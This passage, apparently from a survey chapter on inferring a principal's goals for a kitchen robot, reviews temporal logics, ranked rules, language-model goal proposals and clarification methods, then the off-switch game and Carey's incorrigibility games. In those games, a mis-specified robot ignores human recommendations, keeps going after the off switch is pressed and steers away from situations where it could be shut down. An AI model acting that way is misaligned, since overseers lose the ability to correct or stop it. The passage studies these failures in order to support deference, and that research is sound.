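The formula puts the glasses first when nobody is waiting. When somebody is waiting, it puts the plates first, unless there are so few glasses that they hardly delay anyone. An ordinary LTL formula would need a separate clause for each of these cases. We can also turn graded values into a likelihood by making the probability of a trace proportional to exp(β × value), as Bobu and colleagues do with costs.

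The robot still has to learn the two discount rates and the relative weight of the two parts, and it still needs the proposition *h*. The discounted operators measure only time, so they can represent the risk to the glasses only through how long the glasses stay on the counter. They also do not add up repeated losses. Putting "always" in front of a discounted "eventually" covers every wait in an episode, but the result is the score of the worst wait, so one long wait counts exactly as much as ten equally long ones. This worst-case reading is appropriate for the disk error-correcting procedure that Almagor and colleagues describe, but probably not for a principal with ten impatient guests.

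Adding averages to a logic with discounting also makes some problems undecidable, which means that no program can solve them in every case. One of these is whether a formula holds on all possible traces. Almagor and colleagues prove that when a formula uses discounting alone, a program can always decide whether every run of a finite system scores above a threshold. For exponential discounting, this is no harder in the worst case than the corresponding problem for ordinary LTL. Scoring a recorded demonstration remains easy with averages, so inference could still use formulas that contain them, but it would be harder to prove what a learned formula implies. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) studies a logic with both discounting and averaging, and looks for schedules that score close to the best possible. It restricts the operators in ways that averaging satisfies.

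### Ranked rules, automata and programs

Another way to handle conflicts between goals is to rank rules, as in the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues (2019) proposed for automated cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and the ranking may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

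This is a natural way to say that avoiding injury matters more than keeping to the lane. In the kitchen, the engineer could rank "avoid breakage" above "avoid delay". The robot would then accept a three-minute wait to remove even a 0.001% risk to a glass. A ranking sets priority but no rate of exchange, so no amount of delay outweighs any difference on the higher rule. If the engineer left the rules unranked, the rulebook would not determine which of the two orders is better. If the robot ignored risks below 3%, it could decide the remaining cases by delay, but it would choose wrongly in 25% of the situations on the earlier chart of waits and risks, as often as with a single box. Adding rules with different tolerances would rebuild the staircase.

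Automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, fill the gap that Wolper found. To check the watering rule, an automaton needs one state for odd days, one for even days, and one for failure. Regular expressions can describe the same sets of finite traces, and both still give a yes-or-no verdict.

A program can include arithmetic, so it can state the principal's rule directly as *d* > 10*r*. The scoring programs of Davidson and colleagues show how much else people's goals may contain. Programs leave out less than the other extensions do, but they still need measurements of *d* and *r*, and they don't help when the principal has never decided how much delay is too much.

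### Goals proposed by a model

No system can test every goal in a large grammar. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a method that generates a few plausible goals and tests only those. In the task, a game called Block Words, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word. Each scenario has 9 to 11 blocks, which could spell between 145 and 807 words from the researchers' dictionary.

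At each step, the method works as follows.

1. A simple sequence model, which has learned which letters tend to follow one another, looks at a partial word on the table and proposes *N* complete words.
2. A planner works out how someone aiming for each word would have moved the blocks. The method gives each proposal a weight according to its prior and how well it explains the moves so far, and corrects for how readily the sequence model proposes that word.
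3. The method updates the weights of the words it already had, then draws *N* words from the combined collection in proportion to their weights and discards the rest.

Suppose the blocks *i*, *n* and *k* are already in a stack with *i* on top. The sequence model may propose "pink". If the person then puts *t* on top of the *p* block, "pink" is still a likely completion of "ink", but somebody who wanted to spell it would not have covered the *p*. The move is inefficient under the planner, so "pink" loses most of its weight.

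Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, each of whom played 8 of 16 scenarios, and compared their guesses with the method's. They measured similarity as the overlap between two distributions of guesses, from 0 to 1. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 with each other. The combined method scored 0.33 to 0.36 with the human guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over all the words and 0.30 to 0.32 for the sequence model alone. It matched people best when it used only two hypotheses at a time. The differences are modest, but they favor the view that people think of a few goals and then check them.

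For goal inference by machines, accuracy matters more than resemblance to people. When the sequence model completed any stack on the table, whether or not the person had just worked on it, it gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07 on its own. Adding the planner raised this to about 0.16 with five or more hypotheses. With a better way of choosing the partial word, the average was 0.13 to 0.14 without the planner and 0.16 to 0.18 with it. The planner's filtering can therefore make up for many bad proposals.

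But it cannot help if the true goal is never proposed. Every true word was in the dictionary, so the experiment tested search in a large known space, not the discovery of a goal outside it. The method also divides the probability among the few words it currently holds, so, like the kitchen robot, it can become confident in a bad one. It can recover if one of the new proposals made at each step is good.

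Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave obtaining proposals from large language models to future work. In the kitchen, such a model might generate the hypothesis that the principal puts the plates first when somebody is waiting, because this is a common reason for changing the order of a job. It could do so even if nobody had given the robot the proposition *h*, whereas a search through formulas over *g* and *p* can never go beyond those propositions. An engineer would have to build a detector for waiting people and apply it to old recordings or new episodes before Bayesian inference could test the hypothesis. This test is essential because the hypothesis may be plausible but wrong.

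### What a larger grammar costs

Inference needs more data with each extension. With two propositions, there are four possible kinds of step. If we ignore state names, there are about two million automata with three states and about 11 billion with four. The earlier bound on accidental fits implies that adding the fourth state requires about 12 more labeled traces to keep the same protection.

Larger vocabularies have a similar effect. Suppose engineers give the robot 1,000 new propositions, such as "the radio is on" and "it is raining", all unrelated to the principal's goal. For simplicity, let each be true in as many episodes as there are exceptions. With four exceptions in 20 demonstrations, there is about a 19% chance that at least one proposition is true in exactly the exceptional episodes. The robot could then infer that the plates go first when it rains, and that rule would fit every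 demonstration. With ten exceptions in 50 demonstrations, the chance falls to about one in ten million. A large vocabulary is therefore acceptable if the robot has enough exceptions to learn from and each rule uses only one new proposition.

Letting rules depend on combinations of facts enlarges the grammar much more. There are 256 rules that choose an order for every combination of three yes-or-no facts, and more than four billion for five facts. A prior that strongly favors short rules can limit the effect of these additions, but only up to a point. After 50 demonstrations, a rule that lists every exception fits perfectly, so it would be as probable as "glasses first" even if its prior were almost 700 billion times smaller.

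Enlarging the grammar also makes search harder. The exact method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used as a comparison takes time proportional to the number of candidate goals, which can grow exponentially with the number of parts from which goals are built. Proposing only a few candidates avoids most of this work but does not guarantee finding the best goal in the full set. The fit tests also lose power in a rich grammar.

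Recording how long people wait would help the kitchen robot more than a more powerful logic over *g* and *p* would. Once the waits are in the trace, a short program with one adjustable exchange rate can represent the tradeoff. This adds only one number to learn, so it avoids most of the difficulty of learning with a general-purpose grammar.

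## Handing the decision back to the principal

Engineers need time to add propositions or enlarge a grammar. Meanwhile, a robot that suspects its list lacks the principal's goal still has to decide what to do with the dishes on the counter. It can defer, which means leaving the decision to the principal.

### Responses to an unexplained correction

Suppose the robot is reaching for the glasses when the principal, who has noticed someone waiting, pushes its arm towards the plates. "Glasses first" has nearly all the probability, and it doesn't explain the push. The robot has four options:

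- It can ask what the principal wants. The answer may reveal the missing part of the goal, but the principal has to stop and explain.
- It can pause. This is sensible if an error would be hard to undo, but while the robot stands still, the glasses remain at risk and the other person keeps waiting.
- It can follow the push as a direct instruction and put the plates away. The principal can see who is waiting and the robot can't, so this is probably the right order today.
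- It can discard the push and continue with the glasses, which is right if the principal only bumped into the arm.

Bobu and colleagues think the choice should depend on the setting. They suggest that a robot working with a person on a shared task, such as moving an object, stop and ask whenever its situational confidence β is low for every goal. In some assistive tasks, where the robot works close to a person who occasionally corrects it, they suggest that it may dismiss a correction it cannot explain. They also describe a planner that dismisses such corrections automatically, since a correction with a β of zero for every goal doesn't change the plan.

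A robot that can't explain a push can still comply with it for the rest of the episode without changing its beliefs about the goal. The argument for dismissing the push is that learning from it can distort the parts of the goal that the robot had right, as happened in their experiments, but this only justifies not learning from it. In the kitchen, complying without learning seems the better default, because putting the plates away first is rarely dangerous and a principal whose push has no effect will have to push again.

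### Why the posterior is a poor trigger

Often there is no push, and the robot has to decide whether to ask. Suppose a question causes the principal 1 unit of trouble and the wrong order causes 10. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of choosing the wrong order is above 10%.

After 50 demonstrations, the posterior probability of "glasses first" is 0.9994. Even if the robot treats the remaining 0.06% as the chance that its order is wrong, it expects to lose only 0.006 by acting, so it doesn't ask. But the principal wants the plates first in 20% of tasks, and the robot loses 2 per task on average. The table compares this policy with two others, assuming the principal always answers correctly and wants the plates first exactly when the wait would be long.

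| Policy | Questions per 100 tasks | Wrong orders per 100 tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask when the wait would be long | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

The robot can use the policy with the lowest average loss without knowing how the principal weighs delay against breakage. It only has to measure the wait and notice that its formula tends to fail when the wait is long, for example by estimating β separately for long and short waits. The policy also tolerates some error. If two of every ten exceptions happen on short waits, and the robot still asks in a fifth of all tasks, the average loss is 0.6.

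A lower threshold on the posterior would not produce this policy. After ten demonstrations, the posterior odds favor "glasses first" over "no order required" by only 4 to 1, but putting the glasses first satisfies both formulas. The robot has no reason to ask which is right, because the answer would not change what it does.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis, here a coin of unknown bias, helps slowly. With a prior of 10%, it has a posterior of 30% after 50 demonstrations. Under this hypothesis, the plates should go first about 21% of the time, so the robot expects to lose 10 × 0.30 × 0.21, or about 0.6, and stays silent. After 100 demonstrations, the expected loss is about 1.5 and the robot starts to ask. It then asks in every task, because the catch-all does not account for waiting times.

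### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility has a reason to defer to that person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

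A rational person lets the robot proceed only if U is positive. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so it is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

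Here E is an average under the robot's beliefs. The second term is the harm the person would prevent, and it approaches zero as the robot becomes certain that the action is good.

People also make mistakes, so a confident robot may do better, by its own calculation, if it doesn't wait. Suppose the robot's chosen order is worth 5 if it is right and −5 if it is wrong. The last column assumes that the person decides wrongly 10% of the time.

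| Robot's probability of being right | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.9994 | 4.994 | 4.997 | 4.497 |

In this example, the robot prefers to wait as long as it considers itself less reliable than the principal. The kitchen robot is right 80% of the time and would gain by waiting. If it treats its posterior of 0.9994 as its probability of being right, it will act at once and regard the principal's objections as errors.

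Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C),

where π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply this rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the person's decision depends strongly on the action's value. Their example of a case where it shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press an off switch.

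In simulations, the robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but lowered its value, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in a version of the game where the person signals their preferences to the robot, the robot must be uncertain to keep deferring to someone who is not fully rational.

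This theory supports deference only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave cases where the robot's model is wrong to future work. They do note that a robot may lack a key fact the person has, and may then choose something the person knows to be disastrous. In the kitchen, the missing fact is how long somebody will have to wait.

### Models that remove the reason to defer

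In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed games in which a mistake in the robot's model removes its reason to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the simplest game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action.

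In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however the person behaves.

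An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. After taking the risky action, the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it continues. A hard-coded shutdown helps because the person can recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

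The protection also fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person could shut it down. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, and the person gets nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expected to get by continuing works only if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch. If it gains even a trivial benefit, it will avoid the switch. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

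The faulty robot is uncertain about θ throughout, but the risky action looks better for both values, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to the human. The same is true of the kitchen robot when it is unsure whether the goal is "glasses first" or "no order required". Carey chose his numbers to demonstrate this failure, so the games show that it can happen but not how often. They also show that a designer has to check whether the candidate goals lead to different actions, because a spread-out posterior is not enough to make the robot defer.

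### Obedience and missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what a robot gains or loses by following its own estimate of a person's preferences instead of the person's orders. In the simulations, the person orders one of ten actions at each step. Each action has a value for each of ten features, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of these values. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate.

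If the robot's model is right, this policy beats blind obedience. The robot can correct the person's mistakes because it has learned from many orders what the person generally prefers. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly. Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best possible policy only if the person never errs.

When the robot's model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the true model, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When the model was missing features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than if it had followed every order.

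A robot that infers a person's goal as a set of feature weights follows an order only if some weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose there are two features and three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. The person might have a good reason for the order that depends on a third feature, but the robot would treat it as a mistake. Extra features let the robot explain more orders, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many.

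They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations). For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If its features are adequate, a robot that uses the weights under which the order is most probable should nearly always pass. If it fails too often, it keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

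The test would not help in the kitchen. "Glasses first" explains any single order to start with the glasses, and "plates first" explains any single order to start with the plates. Each order passes on its own, but no formula on the list explains why the orders differ. A designer would have to add a test that covers several orders together, such as the posterior predictive check.

Carey gives another case in which the test fails. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts every choice during the trial period, passes, and then always performs the worse action. In the kitchen, the principal might set the glasses at the back of the shelf. A robot whose only proposition is "the glasses are on the shelf" could predict every episode correctly and then leave the glasses at the edge.

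### The cost of deference

Suppose the principal gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking in every task then has an average loss of 2 (1 for the question plus 0.1 × 10 for the errors), the same as never asking. Asking only on long waits has an average loss of 0.4. Wrong answers therefore weaken the case for asking in every task much more than the case for asking a few well-chosen questions.

People also get tired of questions. Suppose the robot puts the dishes away 20 times a week, four of those times are exceptions, and the principal is willing to answer five questions. If the robot asks every time, it uses up its questions on the first five tasks, which on average include only one exception. If it saves its questions for long waits, it can ask about all four.

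If the principal can't answer during half of the long waits, and the robot puts the glasses first in those cases, the average cost of asking on long waits rises from 0.2 to 1.1. Most of that cost comes from putting the glasses first, so the robot needs a sensible fallback. Once the principal has answered enough times, the robot could put the plates first on long waits without asking, even though no formula over *g* and *p* describes this rule.

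### Questions within the grammar

So far we have assumed that an answer settles what to do in the current task. Whether the answer also improves the robot's idea of the goal depends on how the robot interprets it.

Questions can be better evidence than observation when the robot's list of candidate goals includes the true one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can learn from a single action when every action that is best under the true goal is also best under a more permissive one. For example, if "glasses first" and "no order required" start out equally likely, one glasses-first episode can raise the probability of "glasses first" to at most two thirds, even if people never err. The robot can learn much more by asking whether plates first would also be acceptable.

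*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) lets a robot question its teacher as part of Bayesian specification inference. After watching two demonstrations, the robot performs the task in the way whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5, then asks the teacher whether the result was acceptable. In the paper's example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a formula that requires a plate before the bowl and 0.7 to one that requires only the bowl. Neither formula permits the fork. Placing the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both formulas, so the teacher's answer wouldn't help the robot choose between them. The robot instead places the bowl alone, which only the second formula accepts.

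In simulations with one to six questions, the researchers compared a robot that asked questions this way with one that received the same number of extra demonstrations. Both ended up about equally certain, but the first robot's beliefs were closer to the true formula. The robot that only watched could become confident in a wrong formula. The researchers suspect that repeated, identical demonstrations pushed it towards rules that were too strict.

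The researchers also had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. In the test runs, the robot never set the table incorrectly. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task, and for two of the six who taught the second, in which some pieces were optional. Correct behavior in a few tests is therefore weak evidence that the robot has the right formula. Learning was also easier in the study than it would be in a home, because the researchers chose the goals, the template could express them, and the inference assumed that the teacher's assessments were perfect.

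If the goal is outside the template, the same kind of question can make the robot more certain of a wrong formula. Suppose the kitchen robot puts the plates away first and asks whether this was acceptable. The principal says yes if someone was waiting and no otherwise. Under the simple check with a noise rate of 0.1, each yes multiplies the odds of "no order required" against "glasses first" by nine, and each no divides them by nine. If someone is waiting one time in five, 50 questions produce 10 yeses and 40 noes, which shifts the odds towards "glasses first" by a factor of 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

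Every answer was correct, but the robot lost the important part because it recorded only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" next to a trace that doesn't include the wait. It would have learned more from an open question, such as "When should the plates go first?", if it could use an answer about people waiting.

### Clarification in ordinary language

Language models can represent such an answer without a formula. Researchers have recently built several clarification policies for them, which determine when to ask and what to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to ask, and also rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

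Reducing uncertainty is not always useful, as the choice between "glasses first" and "no order required" showed. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents REVOIR, a system that compares the expected benefit of an answer with the burden of getting it.

1. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user may want, in ordinary language, and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
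2. The system proposes possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under the different descriptions, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be.
3. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is better than that of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Asking at every opportunity also did worse than REVOIR, by about six percentage points.

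In a separate question-answering test where users could correct answers afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. This makes sense for kitchen work too, because the robot has less reason to ask in advance if the principal can say "plates first, please" before anything has gone wrong.

All the users in these tests were language models, and a satisfaction rate below 60% leaves many preferences unmet. REVOIR also calculates the value of a question from its own list of descriptions. If every description recommended putting the glasses first, it would assign no value to asking, like the kitchen robot. It is less likely to have this problem, because its language model can propose "unless somebody is waiting".

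In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to ask questions instead of computing the value of each one. They broke very detailed image descriptions into separate details and removed some to create incomplete requests. The policy, a language model, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the model had to learn to ask about important details early.

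They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, in which participants tried to obtain an image that matched a reference picture. With the trained model, the images matched significantly better, and participants answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. This is better evidence than simulated conversations alone, and it suggests that practice on artificial users carries over to real ones. However, the missing information was easier to state than most of what the kitchen robot lacks. Each missing detail had a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red, and every participant could look at the reference picture. A principal who has never thought about how many seconds of waiting a glass is worth has nothing similar to check an answer against.

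### Letting the principal revise the requirement

If a planner or verification tool still needs a formula, the system can show the principal what the formula means and let them change the requirement. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) does this for signal temporal logic (STL). Its system translates a requirement into a formula, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and asks the user to accept or correct it. A correction can repair a bad translation or add something the original sentence left out.

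In one example, the user wants a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses "eventually", and the system reads it back as requiring the blind to be closed at some point within 300 seconds. The user objects that one instant is not enough, and the second formula uses "always".

Ye and Yin tested the method on 500 requirements written by experts. Strong language models translated about 89% correctly at the first attempt and 98.0% to 99.2% after feedback. A model with three billion parameters improved from 17.6% to 48.0%, but one with half a billion improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, apparently because it was too weak to use the corrections. Most of the gain disappeared when models were told to try again but not what was wrong. The descriptions that users relied on agreed with expert judgments in 99.5% of cases. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions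 with users. They stress that a user's acceptance does not prove that the formula matches what the user intended.

The kitchen principal would probably object to "the plates stay out of the cupboard until the glasses are on the shelf" and add "unless someone would have to wait too long". The system still has to turn this into a formula, so it might propose a limit of 60 seconds. If the principal accepts, the formula replaces the principal's tradeoff with a threshold, but the principal has seen the number and agreed to it. If the principal rejects every number, the system reaches its limit of ten rounds and reports the requirement as unresolved. This works like abstention, but the principal also knows why there is no formula.

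The formula can also leave the tradeoff to the principal. Let *o* mean "the principal has asked for the plates first". Then

(o → (¬g U p)) ∧ (¬o → (¬p U g))

puts the glasses first unless the principal says otherwise. It doesn't describe how the principal weighs delay against breakage, and it doesn't need to. If a request costs the principal as much trouble as answering a question, the average cost is again 0.2 per task, and the robot doesn't even have to measure the wait. But the principal has to be in the kitchen, notice the person waiting, and speak up before the robot starts.
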